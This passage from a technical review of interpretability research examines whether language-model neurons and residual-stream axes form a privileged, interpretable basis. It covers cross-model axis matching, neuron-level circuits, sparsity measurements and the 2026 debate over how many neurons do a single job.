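For every target and all twelve models, the best rotation found by the search did better than the native axes, usually by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning that they match other systems better than random axes do, but not as well as the best axes available.

The gap was smallest for the brain data. With all voxels in the language network included, the average correlations in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second experiment, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the correlation for native axes was about a third of the way from random to best.

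The gap is larger for the nameable properties. When de Varda and colleagues fitted one rotation to all 16 tasks together, it scored between 0.58 and 0.78 depending on the type of task, almost the same as separate rotations. This suggests that a single set of axes can beat the native ones on all the tasks.

But I would not put much weight on this ceiling. The 16 tasks involve only 23 properties, while the stream has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A rotation can point one axis along the best direction for each property and ignore the other axes, which amounts to fitting a linear readout for each property. A fitted readout would beat a single coordinate in almost any network. The comparison between models is more informative because one rotation has to improve the match for hundreds of coordinates at once.

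To see how many coordinates a readout needs, De Varda and colleagues also fitted a linear readout for each property and computed the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few coordinates carry most of the weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native axes than in random rotations. The researchers suggest that this concentration could reduce interference between features, but they did not test this. Because they fitted the readouts themselves, the result doesn't show that the model's later layers read from few coordinates.

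The preference for native axes comes mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The average difference between native and random axes was 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 by the end. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000, and the difference was still growing when training ended. In all but the smallest models, the match between single coordinates peaked early and then fell for both native and rotated axes, while the difference between the two slowly grew. So the growing preference is not just a by-product of the models becoming more alike.

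### Why vision networks might agree more

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; full study published in 2026) found in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that axes recur between people's brains, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in that study come much closer to the best rotation than language models' native axes do.

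De Varda and colleagues tentatively suggest that a language model may need to mix information more than a vision model does, because the same vector has to support word forms, syntax, meaning and reasoning. But the difference between the studies could also come from nonlinearities. The vision study used convolutional networks, which typically apply a nonlinearity to each unit, whereas the language study used the residual stream, which has none. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the two explanations.

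Vision transformers provide some evidence that units can specialise without an elementwise nonlinearity at the layer's output, which their layers also lack. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted one person's brain responses to images from a network's units, then refitted the prediction using only the most useful units. In some vision transformers, a small share of the native units predicted the responses much better than the same share of randomly rotated ones. The effect was stronger when the same architecture learned from captions or unlabelled images than when it learned to classify. The experiment measured whether useful information is concentrated in a few units, but didn't test whether those units recur in another network.

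Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether shared axes help a network perform. They trained 180 small convolutional networks to classify images while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Networks pushed towards the reference axes were more accurate, whichever layer was pushed, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes work better with a given nonlinearity. But the push used the soft matching score, which also depends on the overall geometry of the representation, so pushing a network away from the reference could have damaged that geometry as well as changing the axes.

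### The contravariance theory

Yamins and Nayebi try to explain why single units would converge. They start from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which they call contravariance. Two networks that solve a harder task are therefore more likely to be similar.

Their first theorem is the crease argument: if two networks match up to a linear map on both sides of a nonlinearity, every neuron whose nonlinearity affects the output has its own counterpart in the other network. The theorem also gives a minimum for how many neurons match. Let $d$ be the number of neurons in the layer, and let $m$ be the smallest number of such neurons with which a network of that design can reach a given loss. Then

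$$\text{share of neurons with a counterpart} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}.$$

If a layer has 3,072 neurons and the task requires at least $m = 2{,}000$ of them, at least 65% must match. An easy task has a small $m$, so only a small fraction of neurons is guaranteed to match.

A second theorem starts from a weaker assumption, that the two networks match up to a linear map at a final layer. That match forces the neurons one layer earlier to correspond, which provides the match needed for the layer before that, and so on back through the network, a process Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". The theorem requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that none of its neurons are redundant. It can also fail for certain exceptional weights, which would almost never arise at random but which training could in principle favour. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has established whether real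 networks meet these conditions. They also prove approximate versions of both theorems, but have not calculated the constants needed to make predictions for a particular model.

The available evidence suggests that few individual neurons recur across separately trained language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared MLP neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other models over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the highest correlation obtained with random mixtures of a layer's neurons. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%), compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small and 1% in Pythia-160M.

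The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues say, and many more neurons may match less closely. But if the exact theorem applied, every neuron that the task requires would have a near-perfect match in the other models, and few neurons seem to have one. The models may have many more neurons than the task requires, or their residual streams may match only roughly. GPT-2 also uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the main proofs don't cover, though Yamins and Nayebi expect the argument to extend to it. The neurons that did recur usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma.

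The theory predicts that the residual streams of two models should match up to a linear map, but not coordinate by coordinate. A model's matrices can absorb any rotation of its stream, so the task alone gives no reason to prefer one set of stream axes. Yamins and Nayebi argue that Kapoor and colleagues found no privileged axes in vision transformers in 2025 because that study looked in the residual stream. The small effect in language models doesn't contradict the theory, but it needs another explanation.

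### Whether the stream inherits its axes from neurons

De Varda and colleagues propose that the stream's coordinates get their tuning from MLP neurons. Adam rescales the updates to each entry of the down-projection separately, which could cause a coordinate to receive most of its input from a few neurons. The coordinate would then respond to the same things as those neurons, and if the neurons recur in other models, the coordinate would too.

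The proposal fits the small size of the effect, since few neurons recur strongly. The results at different depths support it less well. If each MLP layer added to the inheritance, one might expect the preference for native axes to grow through the network, but in the comparison between models it was 0.022 a quarter of the way through and 0.020 at the end. The early layers might produce most of the preference, or it might come partly from the embeddings, which also write directly to the stream's coordinates.

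Nobody has tested whether the stream coordinates that recur are the ones driven by recurring neurons. One could rank the coordinates by how few neurons supply most of their input, then check whether the top-ranked ones recur more often and whether the neurons behind them also recur. If so, removing those neurons should reduce the match between models more than removing others with equally large outputs. Another experiment could repeat the rotation test on models trained with OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's rescaling but applies it along random axes. If the native axes still matched better than rotated ones, Adam's usual rescaling along the native axes could not be the whole explanation.

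## Whether neurons give explanations as compact and faithful as learned features

Explaining a behaviour in one model requires a reasonably short list of units that accounts for most of that behaviour. The list can include neurons that don't recur in other models. Most work on circuits has used learned features because researchers believed that any behaviour would involve too many neurons. Arora and colleagues tested that belief on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, and found that neurons did about as well as SAE features.

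Arora and colleagues' main test was subject-verb agreement. Each example pairs an unfinished sentence such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", with a counterfactual version, "The parent", which should be followed by "is". Three of the four sentence templates include a second noun that could mislead the model, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and another 40 to test it.

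### How the test scores a circuit

The test measures the logit difference $D$, which is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To find out what a circuit $C$ can do alone, we set every unit outside it to its average value and let the units inside respond to the sentence as usual. Call the result $D(C)$. Doing the reverse, with only the circuit's units held at their averages, gives $D(\overline{C})$. The intact model gives $D(M)$, and holding all the units at their averages gives $D(\varnothing)$. After averaging each quantity over the test examples,

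$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{D(C) - D(\varnothing)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{D(\overline{C}) - D(\varnothing)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 5, which falls to 1 when all the units are set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is $0.4/4 = 0.1$. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it means that the units outside the circuit recover little of the logit difference on their own. A circuit could be perfectly faithful and still miss a backup mechanism elsewhere, which a high completeness score would reveal.

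A neuron that matters at two tokens counts as two units in a circuit's size. When the units under test are MLP neurons, the attention layers keep running, so the circuit covers only the MLPs' part of the computation.

### How RelP scores a neuron

Choosing a circuit starts with scoring every unit. A neuron can be scored by neutralising it and measuring how much $D$ changes, but Llama has 458,752 neurons at every token, too many to test one by one. A single backward pass gives the slope of $D$ with respect to every neuron. But $D$ is nonlinear, so the slope at one point can be a poor predictor of what happens when a neuron is neutralised. Integrated gradients, the method most circuit work uses, averages the slopes at several points between the counterfactual and the original value. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which took ten backward passes.

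RelP, which they developed at the same time as another group, needs only one. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with simpler ones that give the same output on the sentence in question. It freezes the attention weights and the scale factor in each normalisation step. It also writes SiLU as $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and freezes $\sigma(z)$ at its current value. If a neuron has the value $v(x)$ on the original sentence and $v(x')$ on the counterfactual, its score is

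$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial D_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v},$$

averaged over the training pairs. For example, if a neuron's value is 4 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and the slope is 0.5, its score for that pair is 1.5.

Gated MLPs need a correction because, with $\sigma$ frozen at $s$, a SwiGLU neuron's value is $s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$, a product of two quantities that both depend on $x$. For the earlier neuron, with $g \cdot x = 3$, $u \cdot x = -2$ and a value of about −5.7, multiplying each projection by its slope assigns −5.7 to both the gate side and the up side, which adds up to twice the neuron's value. Credit would double every time a path went through an MLP. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product, and Arora and colleagues prove that this keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer.

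RelP uses the simplified model only to rank the neurons. The faithfulness test runs on the original model, so a bad approximation could select a poor circuit but couldn't make it look better than it is. RelP also seems to work well on units other than neurons. On a benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, its average error was 0.08, about the same as the best older method, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

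### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

With integrated gradients, circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP output, for similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Using RelP instead eliminated the difference between neurons and SAE features, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAEs on the MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help SAEs on the residual stream.

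So earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using MLP outputs instead of neurons and by choosing units with a noisier method.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with public SAEs for the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. An SAE never reproduces its input exactly, so they let an SAE circuit include the leftover error as one more unit, which a circuit of neurons doesn't have. This favors the SAEs in the scores, since the circuit can use the error unit even though nobody can say what it means.

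Several variations gave similar results. Neurons still needed much smaller circuits than MLP outputs when the scoring used no counterfactual sentences, and when the test replaced the activations of excluded units with zero instead of their average. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons again beat MLP outputs by a wide margin and were competitive with SAE features. In the smaller model, enlarging the SAE's dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference.

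This is good evidence that neurons can match public SAEs on one narrow and well-studied behaviour. It doesn't show that neurons are better, and SAEs may be a weak standard of comparison. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for controlling what language models write, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. The comparison between neurons and public SAEs also didn't include an SAE trained on neuron values, as Bricken and colleagues used, so learned directions in the same space might still give smaller circuits.

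A small set of neurons can still need a complicated diagram, because many of the connections between them may matter. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%.

The neurons in the circuits tend to be relevant to grammar. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject and the following preposition are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last noun, just before the verb, the important neurons are in the final layers and respond to verb forms. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Some are odder, such as a neuron in layer 30 that is positive at the end of English phrases that join two names and negative for plural verbs and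 nouns in other languages.

### Whether privilege explains the gain

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons beat MLP outputs because the neurons form a privileged basis and the outputs don't. They present this as a hypothesis, and a short calculation shows why it is plausible. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in a layer's neuron values between the two sentences, and $\Delta m$ the change in its output. Since $m = W_{\text{down}}h$, the chain rule gives

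$$\Delta h \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial h} = \Delta h \cdot W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\frac{\partial D}{\partial m} = \Delta m \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial m}.$$

The left side is the sum of the RelP scores of the layer's neurons, and the right side is the sum for its output coordinates, so both sets of scores have the same total. They differ in how evenly that total is divided. A small circuit is possible when a few units have most of the total, and Arora and colleagues found that neuron scores had a wider spread and more extreme values than output-coordinate scores.

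But the lists differ in more than privilege. There are 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates, so each neuron can have a narrower role. Each output coordinate is also a weighted sum of all the neurons in its layer, so few of them are likely to stay near zero. And the high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, whereas the high-scoring neurons were spread through the whole model.

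A cleaner test would be to multiply the neuron values $h$ by a random rotation, apply the inverse rotation in the down-projection so that the output is unchanged, and search for circuits among the new coordinates. The number of units, their place in the model and their total score would all stay the same. Suppose that two neurons change by $(2, 0)$ and have slopes of $(5, 1)$. Multiplying each change by its slope gives scores of 10 and 0, so a circuit needs only the first neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, the scores are 6 and 4, and a circuit needs both coordinates.

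Arora and colleagues report no such baseline. In their appendix on why neurons do better, they compare neurons only with the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. Their experiments therefore show that neurons are good units for circuits, but not that the privileged basis is the reason.

Rotated neuron values would probably do much worse, because a rotation mixes the few large values with thousands of small ones. That result could mean that the features line up with neurons, or only that the nonlinearity leaves most values small along whichever axes it acts on. Someone who only wants a small circuit may not care which is true, but the argument that a privileged basis makes neurons meaningful units depends on it.

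### The Texas circuit

Subject-verb agreement can take a single step. To see whether neurons also reveal intermediate steps, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had used cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to imitate MLP layers using sparse features, to study the same question in another model, and had found groups of features for the separate steps.

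RelP this time scored each neuron's contribution to the five most likely next tokens. Arora and colleagues kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total, apart from 12 that were active on every task. This left 257. They then picked out 23 by hand whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that matched the categories of the earlier study:

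| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | States in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts in which a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top prediction. Steering five of the six groups changed that prediction in ways that fitted their supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top prediction.

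The match with the earlier study is striking because the model and the type of unit were both different. But people who already knew the six categories formed the groups by choosing neurons whose descriptions fitted those categories. The diagram leaves out the other 234 neurons, which also had high scores. Arora and colleagues also chose a separate multiplier for each group, and a large or negative multiplier can push neurons to values they rarely or never have in normal use. Steering random groups of the same size from the other 234 would show how much the hand-picked groups stand out.

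A test on one neuron is more convincing. Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring member of the "say a capital" group, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, and varied its activation within a modest range, from zero to twice its normal value, on 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas, so the same neuron matters for the step from state to capital across many questions.

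Their experiments on addition show a problem with choosing neurons by description. They gave the model 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer, and found at least one good neuron for each of the ten digits. The best neuron for answers ending in 1 scored higher on a sum with that ending than on a sum without it 99.9% of the time. As a check, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which shouldn't matter for decimal addition, and found none.

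However, that neuron's automatic description mentions the word "and" before items in a list, but not sums ending in 1. Selecting neurons by their descriptions, as in the Texas case, would have missed it. A neuron can have a precise role in a circuit even when its label is wrong, so some neurons that seem unreadable may just have poor labels.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping neurons automatically, which makes it unclear whether the neuron or the group is the right unit of explanation.

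### How many neurons each token needs

A circuit for one behaviour can be small because it leaves out everything else the model is doing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, measures how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token.

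The experts chosen for a token together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active, or 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss on text rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, it would have risen to 2.058 and perplexity would have risen by about 6%, a noticeable but modest increase for removing over 90% of the neuron values.

Their paper accompanies Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. In November, the group inneratom-ai (2026) replied on the forum LessWrong with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which applied the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed, rather than fixing the number of neurons to keep.

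The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, in all four families of ordinary (dense) models. In Gemma 3, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
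| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The last column, calculated from the nominal model sizes, adjusts for the very different size ranges the families cover. Those ranges account for most of the difference between 20.5 and 1.4, but the number needed still grows faster in Gemma 3 than in Granite.

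Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also looks less typical beside these models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons too, the share of neurons kept rose to about 18%. When all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% were needed to stay within the same loss.

The share of neurons a model needs on each token and the number it needs measure different kinds of readability. If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens. When the share is lower, the average neuron matters less often, so its description has less to cover. The number is how many neurons someone would have to look at to account for everything the model does with one token. Larger models therefore seem to have more selective neurons but longer explanations. Neither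 measure shows whether the cases in which a neuron matters have anything in common, which determines whether it does one job.

Part of the selectivity may also come from the router. Expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, but in two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron that receives only a few kinds of tokens can have a simple description without being especially selective. This might not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and the LessWrong group hasn't yet checked whether it does.

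The numbers of neurons needed are upper limits, because the test ranks neurons only by how strongly they activate. A neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector and on what later layers do with that output, so a better ranking could probably keep fewer neurons.

These results are compatible with the 200-neuron circuits. Those circuits only had to account for the choice between two verb forms, and the excluded neurons still supplied their average values. Keeping nearly all of a model's predictions intact is much harder. So we can hope for a short explanation of why the model chose "are" over "is", but a full account of even one token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. To find out whether learned features would shorten that account, we would have to test them in the same models with the same loss budget, counting their reconstruction error as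 part of the loss.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Besides compactness, researchers want units they can use to notice or change what a model is doing. As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons for both uses in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an earlier post on the theory, argues that neurons are easier to interpret if we look at what they write as well as what activates them.

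A neuron can serve as a detector because its activation is a single number that researchers can compare with a threshold. They can also use its output vector for steering by adding it to the residual stream by hand. Neither use requires training. Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and a readout of what their output vectors promote.

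The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This gap is unsurprising because a trained classifier can combine evidence from many neurons and learn how much weight to give each. It also suggests that a concept such as harmfulness is spread beyond the neurons one would pick by reading their descriptions. Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when no labelled examples are available.

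In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods. This is a strong practical result for units that need no training, but it is weaker evidence that neurons are special. Steering uses only a neuron's output vector, which the architecture does not privilege. A large model also has hundreds of thousands of these vectors, so some are likely to lie close to whatever direction a trained method would find.

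Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model. Each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original, so the auditor can compare the two directly, without first training a dictionary and deciding which of its features correspond. This advantage doesn't depend on neurons outperforming a trained detector.

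## Whether a neuron does one job

Detecting or steering with a single neuron works best if the neuron has one stable function, but early research suggested that few neurons do. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Later work found individual neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously an image-model neuron that responded to both cats and cars. In language models, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

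Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. For example, a neuron might respond to both song titles and legal citations. Someone who looked for its strongest activations in a collection of lyrics would call it a music neuron, while someone who searched court records would call it a law neuron.

All of this evidence is about what makes a neuron fire. We could instead judge a neuron's job by what it writes to the residual stream, or by the circuits it belongs to. A neuron that fires on two unrelated kinds of text but always promotes the same next word has two jobs if we go by its inputs and one if we go by its output. Much of the 2026 dispute is about which of these criteria to use.

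### The classic examples reconsidered

Cammarata helped establish the old view, and his October 2026 essay argues that he and others misread the evidence for it. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. If he is right, the neuron always had one job, and people described it at the wrong level. But almost any two pictures have something in common, so finding a shared shape afterwards is weak evidence. A better test would be whether the neuron responds to similar V shapes in pictures of other things, and stops responding to cats and cars when someone edits the V out.

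The other classic example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car in spare directions for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, which undercuts their interpretation. It was the only such circuit they published, and he knows of no other with the right structure.

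Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the early image-recognition network where researchers first studied circuits. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He kept the model size and training data the same but added architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easily interpretable.

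He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons made networks combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons, but they did not.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that InceptionV1 mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, since the mixing disappeared without any extra neurons. They are weaker evidence about language models. The last layer of an image classifier resembles the setting of Zhou and Klindt's theorem, in which a network's final neurons align with the hidden variables behind the classes, so we should expect neurons there to mix concepts unusually little.

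Some older findings from language models fit the idea of broader categories well. The neuron closest to the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' small one-layer model looks like a coarse "foreign language" neuron. The base64 feature is harder to explain this way, because no neuron came close to matching it.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that MLP neurons share unrelated features. One of Linsefors's reasons is that a method for splitting up a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP than there are neurons. Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater.

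### Ninety percent of poles

Cammarata's best-known figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Because a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

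Cammarata thinks most of the remaining untidiness comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its original job to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its triggers were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least legible neurons he could find, and they too had spread to neighbouring cases.

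This history makes the sharing less arbitrary, but it doesn't settle how many jobs the neuron has. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so "related" needs a limit. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He would count this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter rater might count two or three. In small samples that he examined more closely, and going by strong activations alone, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%.

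Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, each pole will have one job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may do one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative. In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would still come to between 18,000 and 37,000.

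It is also unclear how much of the rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% comes from changes in the networks. Cammarata credits both modern models and better tools, and the standard for success has also changed. Running the new audit on an old model, or the old scoring on a new one, would help separate these causes. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

The essay drew great enthusiasm and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, so he and Potts roughly agree on its status. Potts's criticism applies better to the language-model percentages than to the InceptionV1 experiments, which tested a definite prediction about size.

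Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Even if he is right, most neurons could still have a recognisable job, because knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to explain how the whole model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change his view of the field as a whole. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he was not reporting a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

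### What a neuron reads and what it writes

The strongest activations of a neuron can give a misleading idea of its effect. Gerstner and Schütze studied this in gated neurons by comparing the output vector with the gate vector and the up vector. They count two vectors as related if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes:

| Class | Output and up vectors | Output and gate vectors | Usual effect |
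|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Related | Strengthens the direction the neuron detects |
| Depletion | Opposite | Related | Weakens the direction the neuron detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens the up direction if the gate direction is present |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens the up direction if the gate direction is present |
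| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the up direction |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction the neuron doesn't detect |

Take a direction $a$ that represents "the next word is *review*" and a perpendicular direction $b$ that represents "the next word is a verb". A conditional enrichment neuron could have $b$ as its gate vector and $a$ as both its up vector and its output vector. Its effect depends on the stream:

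- If $x = 2a + 3b$, the neuron's value is about 5.7, and it adds $5.7a$. The model now leans more strongly towards "review".
- If $x = -2a + 3b$, the value is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts $5.7a$. It again strengthens what was already there, which this time was evidence against "review".
- If $x = 2a - b$, SiLU turns the gate value of −1 into −0.27. The neuron's value is about −0.54, so it weakens "review" slightly.

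Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron most strongly would see the first case and miss the other two. But one short formula covers all three cases, so it would be odd to say that the neuron has three jobs.

A depletion neuron is easier to mislabel. It can fire when the model already favours "review" and make that word less likely. The examples that activate it most strongly might look exactly like those of a neuron that promotes "review", so a label based on them would get the effect backwards. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found that in all of them enrichment dominated in the early and middle layers, while later layers leaned towards depletion. They suggest that the early layers build up the representations of concepts needed to recall facts, and that the later ones sharpen the prediction.

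They also found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, as if the neuron tested for it twice. So a neuron that reads two directions doesn't necessarily combine two concepts. But the six classes describe only how a neuron's vectors relate to each other, not whether the output vector has a single meaning.

### The neuron that writes "John"

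In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined whether a neuron does one job. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so they treat each neuron as a context-gated steering vector. They read the output vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It contributes "John" to the right answer for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the name of the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't include the name "John".

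The neuron's signs may explain the omission. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in the important cases it adds a multiple of $-o$, where $o$ is its output vector, and $-o$ promotes "John". A positive activation requires the gate and up values to both be negative, and SiLU stays close to zero for negative gate values, so positive activations tend to be small. Which side is called positive is only a convention, so a description based on the neuron's highest activations would cover the side with the least effect.

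This neuron is a clear example of polysemanticity if we judge it by the texts that activate it, since password cracking has nothing to do with the Gospels, but its output has one simple job. The better description depends on what we use it for. We need the neuron's output to explain why the model answered "John". But the neuron would be a poor detector of talk about hacking, because Bible study would also activate it.

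Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the most direct evidence that neurons rarely mix unrelated things in their outputs, but it covers only concepts added at the same time. A neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative never adds both at the same time, so it doesn't count against the claim. Neither does a neuron whose output has no recognisable meaning. The finding is compatible with the many vocabulary channels that Avrahamy and colleagues found in single neurons, as long as most of a neuron's channels are related or too weak to matter.

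If the figure holds up, it is probably a result of training, because the architecture doesn't single out neurons on the write side. Adding the output vectors of two randomly chosen neurons should usually give a vector with two unrelated meanings. If single output vectors more often have a single meaning than these sums do, training must have made them that way.

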